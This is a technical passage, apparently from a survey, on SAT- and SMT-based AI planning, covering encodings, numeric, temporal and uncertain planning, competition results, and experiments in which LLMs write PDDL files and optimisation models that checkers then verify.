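An objective function ranks the valid plans, and the ranking can greatly change the answer. On a standard logistics problem, Kautz and Walser report that the SAT-based planner SATPLAN returned plans with 63 actions on average. Their own system, ILP-PLAN, used local search to try to minimise the weighted number of actions. It found a plan with 54 actions and six flights in 27 seconds, and one with 52 actions and four flights in 53 minutes. All these plans took 11 steps, the fewest possible. Three flights are enough if a single plane makes a circular trip around the airports, but that takes at least 13 steps, so no plan has both the fewest steps and the fewest flights.

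The weights in this experiment were 0.5 for a flight, 0.1 for a truck drive and 0.05 for loading or unloading. Kautz and Walser tuned them in earlier runs to favour short plans. They were sensible for comparing planners on a benchmark, but they are not prices. A freight company that used them would treat every flight as being as expensive as five truck drives, whatever the distance.

Suppose the objective in the single-delivery example is to minimise fuel. The solver returns the plan load, drive, unload and proves that no plan burns less than 6 units. But the real truck, heavily loaded on a hilly road, needs 11 units for the trip. It leaves A with 10 and runs out before reaching B, with the package still on board. The proof of optimality is still correct, because it covers only the plans that the domain description allows, and in that description the trip uses 6 units. If the description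 had set the trip's fuel use at 11, the fuel equation would have given −1 and the solver would have reported that no plan exists.

The equation can therefore contain either the truck's true fuel consumption or a wrong figure. A plan validator doesn't catch the error, since it subtracts the same 6. With the earlier description, which left out fuel, the driver would have received the same three actions and run out of fuel at the same point. The richer language lets someone enter the truck's consumption, but they still have to measure it.

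An objective also changes what happens when a description leaves out a cost. Suppose two roads lead to B, a bridge road that uses 6 units of fuel and a valley road that uses 8, and the description omits a large toll on the bridge. A SAT solver might return either road, depending on the details of its search. A MILP solver that minimises fuel returns the bridge road every time. If the toll were on the valley road, the same omission would do no harm, so the harm depends on whether the missing cost tends to fall on options that score well on the objective.

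Adding an objective usually makes a solver leave out precautions if the description doesn't mention the harm they prevent. Suppose strapping down the package is an optional action that takes five minutes, and the description does not mention breakages. A solver that minimises time will leave out the strapping in every plan, whereas a solver without an objective may include it or leave it out. Adding a term for breakages would fix this case, if someone thinks of breakages and can say roughly how much weight to give them against time.

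### Joining SAT to arithmetic

Integer programming treats every clause as arithmetic, which suits fuel better than logic. In Wolfman and Weld's system, LPSAT, a SAT solver handles the clauses, and some of its variables are *triggers* that switch on an equation or inequality when they become true. A linear programming routine checks whether the active constraints can all hold. In the round-trip problem, setting both a drive and a return to true would switch on two equations that conflict with the starting level and the lower limit. LPSAT then looks for a minimal set of conflicting constraints and adds a clause that stops the search from trying that combination again.

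Wolfman and Weld tested LPSAT on logistics problems with fuel, distances and refuelling depots. Learning from conflicts made it about 10,000 times faster. Even so, the hardest problem took more than an hour, and another took 20 minutes to translate before the solver could start. The numbers LPSAT returns satisfy all the constraints but are not guaranteed to be the best.

Adding numbers also made a new kind of error possible in the translation. In the earlier example, one of the two vans must always stay at the depot. Suppose the description records each van's absence as a number, 0 or 1, and a van may leave only if the other's number is 0. LPSAT's encoding prevents two actions from sharing a step if one sets a number that the other also changes, but not if the other only tests it. Both vans could therefore leave in the same step. Wolfman and Weld give a pair of actions with this structure,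 and acknowledge that their plans are correct only if the actions in a step happen at exactly the same time.

Solvers that combine SAT search with arithmetic or other specialised reasoning are now called SMT solvers, for *satisfiability modulo theories*. They still need the whole formula written out first, which Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, called the most fundamental limitation of the approach. The formula for one airport traffic problem, which had no numeric quantities, contained 250,000 variables and nearly 14 million clauses.

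One remedy is to fit more actions into each step. *Symbolic Numeric Planning with Patterns* (2023) introduces PATTY, a planner that starts from a *pattern*, a sequence of actions that can occur in that order within a single step. With the pattern load, drive, unload, the truck problem needs only one step, and in principle a suitable pattern can reduce any solvable problem to a single step. On benchmarks from the 2023 planning competition, PATTY did better than the other planners of its kind in every domain.

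Hierarchical planners have been slower to support numbers. These planners need actions and also *methods*, which are recipes for breaking a task such as "deliver the package" into smaller tasks. In *Towards Numerical TOHTN Planning with SMT-based HTN-SAT Encoding*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) knew of only two earlier hierarchical planners that could reason about quantities, Siadex and Aries. They took an existing SAT encoding and added a numeric variable for each quantity at each position in the plan. They also added frame axioms for the numbers.

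No standard benchmarks existed, so the team wrote seven families of 20 problems each, including one about deliveries with limited fuel. With ten minutes per problem, their planner solved 91 of the 140, Aries 48 and Siadex 42. Siadex scored better for speed in two of the families. These are first results on the team's own problems, but the encoding is simple and the planner uses Z3, an ordinary SMT solver with no special knowledge of planning.

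### Durations and deadlines

The steps in a SAT encoding have an order but no length. A three-hour drive and a ten-minute unloading each take one step. In temporal planning, each action has a duration, actions can overlap, and some conditions must hold throughout an action. Many of these requirements are linear too. If S(a) is the hour at which action a starts, then S(unload) ≥ S(drive) + 3 makes unloading wait until a three-hour drive is over. Another inequality can set a deadline.

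*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the machine-checked approach of Abdulaziz and Kurz to problems with both time and numbers. The method translates these problems into networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A separately verified program then checks the evidence that no plan exists. In some cases the system is about as fast as unverified planners.

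The guarantee covers less than the one for classical planning. A fuel level from 0 to 10 in whole units raises the truck problem's 32 possible states to 352, which still limits the length of a shortest plan. If a quantity has no upper limit, as with money in an account, the number of states is infinite and sets no such limit. Planning with unbounded numbers is *undecidable*, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. The 2025 theorem therefore applies only where the system can work out limits for each quantity. It also requires that the quantities be whole numbers and that no action overlap with another occurrence of itself.

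### Facts that nobody knows in advance

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows whether the bridge is open. Suppose nobody knows, and the person writing the formula leaves out the start clause for RoadOpen. The solver can then set RoadOpen₀ to true and return a plan that crosses the bridge. Its satisfying assignment contains both a plan and a possible state of the world in which the plan works.

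To rule out this kind of luck, the formula has to require that the plan work in every possible case. *Quantified Boolean formulas* (QBF) do this with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). Let x mean that the bridge is open and y that the driver takes it. Suppose the driver otherwise takes a ferry, which runs only when the bridge is closed. The trip then succeeds exactly when x and y have the same value. The formula ∀x∃y(x ↔ y) is true because there is a right choice for each state of the bridge, but ∃y∀x(x ↔ y) is false because no single choice is right for both. If the driver can look at the bridge before choosing, only the first formula needs to be true, but the plan has to include an instruction to look.

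In *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (1999), Rintanen encoded conditional plans in QBF. Each formula is true if there is a plan that, for every combination of unknown facts, has an execution that reaches the goal. This is a harder problem than SAT. A validator can check a classical plan by running through it once, but a conditional plan for 20 roads that may each be open or closed must work in more than a million cases. Rintanen proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time translation into SAT exists, even for plans of moderate length. His experiments covered only simple problems.

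Requiring success in every case is often too strict, because almost any delivery can fail somehow. In *stochastic satisfiability*, some variables have probabilities attached, and the solver looks for the plan most likely to make the formula true. If the bridge is open nine times in ten, always taking it succeeds with probability 0.9, while checking first and using the ferry when necessary succeeds every time, as long as the fuel lasts. Majercik and Littman (2003), in *Contingent planning under uncertainty via stochastic satisfiability*, built a planner of this kind called ZANDER for problems with a fixed number of steps, in which actions have random effects and the planner can only partly observe the state. It was competitive with seven other leading planners on a range of problems.

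Both methods can handle uncertainty about the truck's fuel consumption, but only within the range given in the description. If the description allows 5, 6 or 7 units, the solver finds a plan that works for all three, but the truck that burns 11 still stops short of B. If the range extends to 11, a solver that has to guarantee success reports that no plan exists. That is correct for this truck, but the dispatcher would get the same answer for a truck that burns 6 and could have made the delivery with fuel to spare.

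## What planning competitions showed about solvers and encodings

A correct encoding is of little use if no solver can find a satisfying assignment in a reasonable time. In 1992, that seemed the likely outcome. Kautz recalled in 2006 that the idea began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and did not seem practical for planning. Researchers have since timed SAT-based planners against specialised ones many times, and the winner has depended on the solver, who wrote the formula and which problems the planners had to solve.

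### The 1996 experiments

Kautz and Selman's 1996 results first made the method look practical. They compared it with Graphplan, then one of the fastest planners, which searches its layered graph without converting it into clauses. They gave SAT versions of the same problems to two solvers, Tableau and Walksat. Tableau searches systematically, so it can eventually prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Walksat starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and makes it true by flipping one of its variables. It usually flips the variable that makes the fewest other clauses false, but sometimes chooses at random to avoid getting stuck. Walksat can be very fast, but it cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

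The problems came from three domains: moving cargo by rocket, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, and restacking blocks. Some formulas came from a program that converted Graphplan's graph into clauses. Kautz and Selman wrote the others by hand. These are the times in seconds for finding a shortest plan:

| Problem | Actions in plan | Graphplan | Tableau, graph formula | Walksat, graph formula | Walksat, hand-written formula |
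|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 34 | 520 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Logistics | 65 | – | 23,040 | 240 | 1.9 |
| Blocks, smaller | 18 | 27,115 | – | – | 22 |
| Blocks, larger | 36 | – | – | – | 937 |

A dash means that the program found no plan within ten hours or that the formula was too large for the solver. On the smaller blocks problem, Graphplan took more than seven hours and Walksat took 22 seconds.

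The larger blocks problem has 19 blocks. A simple method that moves blocks to the table and then rebuilds the stacks takes 58 actions and temporarily puts 12 blocks on the table. Walksat found a 36-action plan that temporarily puts only one block there. Tableau proved that no shorter plan exists, although it could not find the 36-action plan.

Many researchers had concluded from the failure of provers such as Green's that planning needs specialised algorithms. Kautz and Selman argued that the failure showed only that theorem proving in first-order logic scales badly. They also reported a counterexample, an artificial domain that tests whether a planner can put actions in the right order, where Graphplan scaled better than either solver.

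The last column of the table combines two changes, a different search method and a formula written by experts. The rocket problem roughly separates their effects. Switching from Graphplan to Walksat on the graph formula cut the time from 520 seconds to 4.7 seconds, and using the hand-written formula cut it further to 0.1 seconds. For the blocks problems, only the hand-written formulas worked.

Ernst and colleagues measured part of this effect a year later. One advantage of the hand-written blocks formulas was that they included extra facts, such as that a block cannot be clear and have something on it. Removing these facts raised Walksat's time from 27 seconds to 72 on the smaller blocks problem, and from 380 seconds to more than 7,000 on a problem of intermediate size. The extra facts mattered more on the larger of these two problems. They cannot explain the whole gap on the smaller one,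 since 72 seconds is far less than seven hours, even allowing for different computers.

### Replacing the expert with a compiler

Ernst and colleagues' compiler was part of MEDIC, which Kautz calls the first complete implementation of the method to accept STRIPS descriptions. MEDIC identifies facts that no action can change, such as which objects are blocks, and uses them to discard impossible actions. This and other techniques could halve the number of variables and shrink a formula by 80%. Its best formulas were at most about twice the size of the hand-written ones.

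A formula's size turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it was to solve. Kautz and Selman's *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning* describes Blackbox, which builds Graphplan's graph from a STRIPS description, converts it into clauses, simplifies them and passes them to a choice of solvers. While building the graph, Blackbox finds pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together and adds a clause for each pair.

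For one logistics problem, Blackbox's formula had 2,709 variables and 27,522 clauses, while MEDIC's had 3,510 variables and only 16,168 clauses. The two formulas are logically equivalent. A solver called satz-rand solved Blackbox's formula in five seconds, but Kautz and Selman found no settings that let it solve MEDIC's in 24 hours. Blackbox's extra clauses follow from the rest of its formula, but they let the solver detect dead ends sooner.

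Blackbox also allowed a cleaner comparison with Graphplan, because the two programs run identical code until the graph is complete. On the same logistics problem, Graphplan took 31.5 minutes. On the hardest problem in the set, Graphplan found no plan in 24 hours, while Blackbox took 28 seconds. Automatic encodings had also caught up with the hand-written axioms of the older system, which needed three and a half minutes to generate the formula for that problem and seven seconds to solve it.

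Some of the improvement came from adding randomness to a systematic solver. If such a solver makes a bad choice early, it can spend hours in a part of the search space that contains no solutions. Satz-rand chooses at random among the most promising variables and starts again after a set number of dead ends. On the hand-written formula for the hardest logistics problem, these changes reduced the solving time from 1.8 hours to 1.6 minutes.

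Blackbox did badly on problems where only one action can happen at a time. For a blocks problem with 15 blocks and 28 actions, the standard formula had about 2.5 million clauses, and the solver ran out of memory. The solver took 1.3 hours on a more compact version of the formula. Kautz and Selman had deliberately chosen problems for which finding the shortest plan was much harder than finding a longer one, and for which searching the graph took longer than building it. Their results hold for problems of that kind but could not show how common such problems are.

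### Three competitions and a "fluke"

The International Planning Competition began in 1998 with five planners and a new common language, PDDL. Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2011), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, argue that competitions are better evidence than researchers' own experiments because they compare more systems and the organisers choose the problems. The competitions of 2000 and 2002 put planners with hand-written knowledge about each domain in a separate track. Critics objected that scores in this track meant little without a measure of the work of tailoring each planner. Nobody found a good way to measure that work, and no hand-tailored planner entered in 2004.

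In the 1998 competition, Blackbox performed about as well as the best entrants, most of which were variations on Graphplan. Kautz and Selman thought the problems were a poor test of search. They considered nearly all of them either "too easy", because any search could find the plan once the planning graph existed, or "too hard", because the graph became unmanageably large before Blackbox could convert it into clauses.

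Graphplan-style planners and heuristic search planners dominated the 2000 competition, which had 16 entrants. Kautz calls Blackbox's performance "abysmal". No version of Satplan (Kautz's name for the family of SAT-based planners he and Selman started) entered in 2002, when the competition focused on time and numbers. By then, many researchers had dismissed the success of 1996 as a fluke.

A typical heuristic search planner moves forward from the start state and estimates how far each new state is from the goal. Many planners get this estimate from a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. In the truck example, the simplified problem still takes three actions (load, drive and unload), so the estimate is correct. If the truck also has to finish at A, the real plan needs a fourth action to drive back, but the estimate remains three because in the simplified problem the truck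 is still at A after driving to B.

The estimate works much better in some domains than in others, and the early benchmarks suited it. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, attribute much of the "spectacular performance" of these planners to structural similarities among the traditional test problems. Five of the seven domains in the 1998 competition were variants of a transportation problem.

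The early competitions also compared planners that solved different problems. An *optimal* planner guarantees something about the quality of its plan, for example that no plan has fewer steps, while a *satisficing* planner guarantees only that its plan is correct. In the blocks world, a program can quickly find a plan at most twice as long as necessary, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Proving that no shorter plan exists can also take most of a solver's time. On one logistics problem, Blackbox took 2.1 minutes when it could give up on a horizon after a few restarts. With the solver satz, it took 45 minutes to find an equally good plan when it had to rule out each shorter horizon.

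Hoffmann and Edelkamp, who organised the deterministic part of the 2004 competition, considered it unfair to rank the two kinds of planner together. Anyone who wanted a valid plan quickly in the domains of the time therefore had good reason to dismiss SAT-based planning. That did not mean the method was worse at finding shortest plans or would do badly in other domains.

### The return in 2004

The 2004 competition put optimal and satisficing planners in separate tracks. Seven systems entered the optimal track, including a new implementation called Satplan04. The judges rated it the fastest and most robust planner in five of the seven domains and second best in the other two. *Optiplan* (2011) reports that Optiplan, the integer-programming planner, came second in four domains, though in two of these it was about ten times slower than Satplan04.

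Entrants defined "optimal" differently. Some planners minimised the number of actions, while Satplan04 and Optiplan minimised the number of steps. A plan with the fewest steps can still contain unnecessary flights, as the logistics plans in the previous section did.

Satplan04 used no new encodings. For lack of time, its designers even left out the routine for finding incompatible pairs that had been so important to Blackbox. Kautz therefore attributes the comeback to better solvers and to problems that were intrinsically harder than those of earlier competitions. To show the effect of the solvers, he ran six of them on formulas from the 2004 airport domain, all on the same computer. The table gives rounded figures, with times in seconds. A dash means that the solver crashed or failed within 24 hours:

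| Variables | Clauses | Sato (1997) | satz (1997) | zChaff (2001) | Jerusat (2002) | MiniSat (2003) | Siege (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 31,000 | 13.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10,700 | 144,000 | – | 4.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 34,300 | 750,000 | – | – | 13.9 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 40,300 | 895,000 | – | – | 14.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 249,700 | 13.8 million | – | – | 847 | 79.6 | 27.8 | 12.7 |

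Since the formulas and the computer stayed the same, the differences come entirely from the solvers. The two solvers from 1997 could handle only the smallest formulas, while those from 2003 and 2004 solved the largest in under 30 seconds. The comparison covers only the satisfiable formula for the shortest plan, not the unsatisfiable formulas for shorter horizons.

The other half of Kautz's explanation rests on theoretical work by Hoffmann, which showed that planners could solve many of the earlier domains optimally with little backtracking, whereas several of the 2004 domains had no obvious shortcut. Kautz argues that hard problems are the right test for a general planner, because people can write a fast special-purpose program for an easy domain. In his words, "Planning is what we do when evolution, experience, and algorithmic analysis fails." But he accepts that many everyday planning problems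 are easy, especially when a slightly longer plan will do. The separate tracks probably contributed to the comeback too, although Kautz does not list them as a cause. With separate tracks, Satplan04 no longer had to compete with planners that did not have to prove their plans optimal.

None of the six solvers contains planning code, so Satplan04 benefited from work by people who may not have had planning in mind. Some knowledge of planning can still help a solver. Kautz and Selman cite a 1998 experiment by Giunchiglia and colleagues in which a general solver became dramatically faster when given a list of the variables that represented actions.

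### SAT-based planners in 2026

Satplan04 and Rintanen's planner Madagascar both *ground* the domain description, which means they list every action with every possible combination of objects. In large domains, grounding itself can be the obstacle. If an action involves four objects and there are 1,000 objects, the list could have a trillion entries for that action alone.

*Lifted* planners avoid the full list. *Encoding Lifted Classical Planning in Propositional Logic* (Höller and Behnke, 2022) introduced LiSAT, a lifted SAT encoding with separate variables for the type of action at each step and the objects involved. Like the causal encodings of 1996, LiSAT links each precondition to an earlier action that makes it true, so the formula grows with the square of the plan's length.

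Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, keep the actions lifted but represent the state explicitly at each step. Where possible, they replace groups of facts that exclude each other, such as the possible locations of a package, with a single location written in binary digits. Their formula grows only in proportion to the plan's length. They tested it on 882 problems that are hard to ground, with 30 minutes for each. The table gives the number of problems that each planner solved, using its best settings where they tried several:

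| Planner | Method | Shortest plan required | Any valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipe and Behnke | SAT, partly grounded | 463 | 593 |
| LiSAT | SAT, lifted | 427 | 606 |
| Madagascar | SAT, grounded | 102 | 284 |
| Powerlifted | Heuristic search, lifted | 168 | 742 |
| CPDDL | Heuristic search, lifted | 220 | 363 |
| Fast Downward | Heuristic search, grounded | 216 | 666 |

SAT-based planning clearly outperforms heuristic search when the plan must be as short as possible. SAT-based planning with the new encoding solved more than twice as many problems as the best heuristic search planner.

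When any valid plan will do, Powerlifted solved the most problems overall, but one domain, GED, supplies 312 of the 882 problems, and both SAT encodings do badly there. Without GED, the new encoding solved 516 problems, LiSAT 496 and Powerlifted 456. If each of the nine domains counts equally, Powerlifted comes first again, with the new encoding second. The new encoding solved all 40 blocks problems, while Powerlifted solved 22. On the 40 planetary rover problems, Powerlifted solved all of them and the new encoding only 12. Because the planners have different strengths, Filipe and Behnke suggest using both kinds together.

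Madagascar's low score is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary problems, because Filipe and Behnke used benchmark problems that are hard to ground. The same applies to Fast Downward.

Solvers are still improving too. *Dsat* (Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche, 2026) describes a SAT solver whose variables can have many values, so a single variable can represent the choice of action at a step. The solver was tested on formulas from 38 blocks problems, including unsatisfiable formulas for the four horizons just below the length of the shortest plan. On the largest problems, which had 23 blocks, 1,058 possible actions and plans of about 75 steps, Dsat took about two seconds per formula, while CaDiCaL, a leading conventional solver, took about 90. Zhang and colleagues consider their system competitive with Fast Downward in this domain. In 1996, Walksat took more than 15 minutes to solve the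 19-block problem, whose plan had 36 actions, and two experts had to write the formula.

### Realistic problems on paper

All these comparisons measure how well programs search a given description. Filipe and Behnke checked their plans with the validator VAL, which reads the same PDDL files as the planners.

The organisers of the 2004 competition tried to make the benchmarks more realistic. Most earlier benchmarks were invented with some real situation in mind. Hoffmann and colleagues instead started from five possible applications: controlling ground traffic at an airport, moving oil products through pipelines, checking communication protocols, restoring electricity after a fault and setting up mobile communications.

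They had to simplify all five, and they describe the changes as "often drastic". The airport domain kept the general structure of the application. The pipeline domain lost so much that, in their view, they could just as well have invented it. They had limited room to do better, because the problems could not be too easy or too hard for the planners of the day, and 11 of the 19 entrants could read only STRIPS or slight extensions of it.

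When organisers adapt a domain to a simple language, a valid plan may not work in practice, as the lift domain Elevator showed in 2000. The domain came from a real application, but its STRIPS version let the planner decide when each passenger got in or out. Passengers would not board or leave at the wrong floor, but the planner could stop at the right floor and keep someone waiting outside. In a real building, that person would walk in, so a plan that depended on leaving them behind could pass every check and still fail in use.

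In 2004, the organisers tried to prevent this by translating complicated conditions into STRIPS instead of dropping them. The STRIPS version of the airport domain means the same as the version in the richer language, but is more awkward to write. The translation preserved whatever realism the richer description had, but could not make the domain more realistic.

Hoffmann and colleagues claim only that a domain that starts from an application is more likely to contain structure that matters there, and that it gives later researchers a direction for improvement. Those researchers can compare the airport description with a real airport and add what is missing. The competition scored planners on running time and plan quality, which a computer can measure without any information about a real airport. It did not include a comparison between the description and an airport.

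## Experiments with world descriptions learned or written by machines

Planning competitions test planners on domain descriptions written by people. In other experiments, a machine produces the description, a planner or solver uses it to find a plan, and researchers check whether the description was right. The machine may be a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which writes the description from a request in English. It may also be a neural network that learns from recorded data how actions change the world.

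### From an English request to a PDDL file

A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the start state and the goal, and sometimes a quantity to minimise.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a domain file from a human expert and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the problem file. The prompt contained the user's request and one worked example from the same domain. The planner Fast Downward then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated it back into English.

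The team tested seven domains with 20 tasks each. Without a planner, GPT-4 found the best plan for at most 35% of the tasks in any domain. In one problem, it put block b3 on b5 and two steps later tried to put b2 on b5 as well. With the planner, it found the best plan for 95% of the tasks in which robots carry objects between rooms and for 90% of the blocks tasks, but for none of the tasks in which robots paint floor tiles. When the prompt contained no example, the success rate was zero in every domain.

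Most failures came from problem files that left out part of the start state. In the painting domain, for instance, GPT-4 left tiles disconnected, so no plan existed. Such failures are easy to notice because the user gets no plan.

### Solvable files that pose the wrong problem

Other mistakes make a problem easier instead of impossible. Suppose block b2 is on b3, block b1 stands alone, and the user asks for every stack to be turned upside down. The correct goal has b3 on b2, with b2 and b1 on the table. If the LLM writes only that b3 must be clear, with nothing on top of it, the planner returns a plan with one action, lifting b2 off b3. A plan validator accepts this plan because it achieves the goal in the file. But b3 is still on the table, and the robot is left holding b2.

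*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often LLMs write files like this correctly. It pairs 145,918 English descriptions with reference problem files, with 15,943 pairs for testing. A generated file counts as correct if it describes the same problem as the reference file. Object names may differ, and the goal may leave out facts that follow from the others. In the example above, the goal need not include the fact that the robot's hand is empty, because it already specifies where all three blocks are.

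Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% could be parsed, 94.4% could be solved and 24.8% were correct. Part of the gap between solvable and correct files arose because the models often declared types for the objects, as many published versions of these domains do, although the domain files in the prompt had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, so GPT-4o misunderstood the task less often than the benchmark's main score suggests.

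Newer models have almost closed the gap on this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts, with feedback after each one from a parser, a planner, the validator VAL and an LLM "critic" that compared the file with the English text. The table shows results for Planetarium problems when the prompt contained no example. The 2024 row comes from the original study, which allowed only one attempt:

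| Model | Problems | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15,943 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on 60 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The descriptions were also fairly formal and close in structure to PDDL, which makes them easier to translate than a typical customer request.

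The results were much less clear for PDDL 2.1, the version of the language with numbers and durations. The automatic checks accepted between 93% and 100% of the files written by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A file can describe the task properly without matching the reference, so the true share of correct files could be anywhere between the two figures.

The checks can miss an omitted objective, as they did with one PDDL 2.1 file written by GPT-4.1-mini. The user wanted a planetary rover to collect a soil sample at a distant point and send the results to its lander, and asked the planner to "minimize the recharge counter". The file gave the rover's position, its routes, its energy level and the correct goal. It also set the recharge counter to zero, but omitted the instruction to minimise it. Without that instruction, a plan with five stops for recharging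 is as good as a plan with none. The planner found a plan, and VAL and the critic both accepted it. A person found the omission by comparing the file with the request.

In all these experiments, the LLM received a correct domain file. An LLM that must also write the file can make more errors. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes an LLM that created two predicates, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", for the same fact. If painting a tile makes "tile-clear" false but moving onto it requires only "tile-free", the planner can send a robot across wet paint.

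### Optimisation models written by LLMs

LLMs also write integer programs and other optimisation models, and the same gap appears there. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested 11 LLMs on 561 tasks. Of the 6,171 runs, 69.1% gave the correct objective value. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Correct value | Solver reported an optimum, but the value was wrong | Solver reported no optimum |
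|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 10 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 23 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 36 | 83 |

When the solver reported an optimal solution, the value was wrong in 2% of cases for Gemini, 5% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude. Most failures were visible to the user because the solver did not report an optimum.

Harder problems can produce far more silent errors. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites an experiment on problems that combine several requirements. The solver found a feasible solution to DeepSeek-V3.2's programs 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of the model's formulations were correct.

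Even a correct objective value does not prove that the LLM wrote down the right problem. Suppose an LLM leaves the tank's capacity out of its model of the truck delivery. The solver still correctly finds that the trip takes at least 6 units of fuel. The error changes the answer only when someone asks for the round trip, which needs 12 units from a tank that holds 10.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, checked whether the mathematics an LLM wrote matched the program it produced for the solver. Their system uses an SMT solver to look for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids. The two versions pose the same problem if no such decision exists and both rank the allowed decisions in the same order. The team tested 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. The two versions matched in 43.2% of the outputs, and 27.1% of the answers were correct.

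The system then repaired the outputs, often by generating a new program directly from the mathematics. This raised the share of programs that matched the mathematics to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of the answers were correct. In nearly half of the thousands of cases, the program matched the mathematics but the answer was still not correct, which shows that translation correctness does not guarantee a correct description.

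### Checking a description without a reference answer

A dispatcher with a new problem has no reference answer like those that come with benchmarks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this difficulty as circular, because checking whether a formal description has the right meaning requires another formal description already known to be right.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, partly solve this problem. A problem written in English usually makes clear what each number is for. If 200 is a budget, for example, a larger budget cannot make the best plan worse. Their program changes one or a few numbers at a time, solves the model again and checks whether the result moves in a permitted direction. In one illustration, raising the budget from 200 to 401 increases the lowest possible cost from 3,540 to 3,890, so the model must be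 wrong.

These tests flagged none of the faithful models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. An earlier method, which flagged any model whose result changed by less than a set threshold, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the faithful models. Li and Hai also proved that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. One is a constraint that does not affect the result for any of the numbers tried. Another is a single coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor, as when someone confuses units, although the tests can sometimes catch this by swapping the figures for two similar items.

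All the tests compare the model with the text, so, like a plan validator, they cannot catch a wrong figure for the truck's fuel consumption if the text gives the same figure.

Asking another LLM to check the description is more flexible but less reliable. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that LLMs can find errors in solver code but hardly ever in the optimisation model behind it. In one case, an LLM left out the rule that whatever flows into a junction must also flow out. It added the rule only after being prompted to identify the problem type, a standard maximum-flow problem. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from the critic, which used GPT-4.1-mini, and agreed with 13 after reviewing them by hand. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

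### Models suggest and checkers test

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the LLM suggest a complete plan instead of writing a problem for a planner to solve. External checkers test the plan, and if they report faults, the LLM tries again. "Hard" checkers test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or a travel plan stays within budget. "Soft" checkers assess matters such as style, and may be LLMs.

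With VAL as the checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the LLM solved 82% of blocks problems, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 in a single attempt. It also solved 70% of logistics problems. When misleading names replaced the usual ones in the blocks domain, it solved only about 10%, because it rarely suggested a plausible plan.

If every hard checker is sound, any plan the loop returns satisfies all the conditions they test. This holds however unreliable the LLM is, because the checkers reject a bad suggestion and the loop runs another round. If the loop finds no plan, one may still exist that the LLM failed to suggest. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions that nobody included in the checkers.

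Plan validators such as VAL cannot check whether the domain description they use is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that an LLM can also help write this description, with a human expert correcting and approving it. The expert does this only once per domain, which saves a lot of work. But if the expert overlooks a missing precondition, VAL will not reject later plans for violating it.

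### Planning with no solver at all

The claim that LLMs cannot plan on their own was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave LLMs the PDDL files for 360 new problems in eight domains and did not let them use any tools. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second test, random strings replaced all the names in the files, which makes no difference to a classical planner:

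| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the LLMs' plans had more than 200 steps. Results varied by domain. On planetary rover problems, Gemini solved 16 of 45, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. The LLMs also used far more computing power. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

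A planner adds little when the LLM already solves nearly every problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared LLMs with and without a PDDL pipeline on four sets of easier problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. GPT-5.4 did much better with the pipeline, solving every problem in three of the sets.

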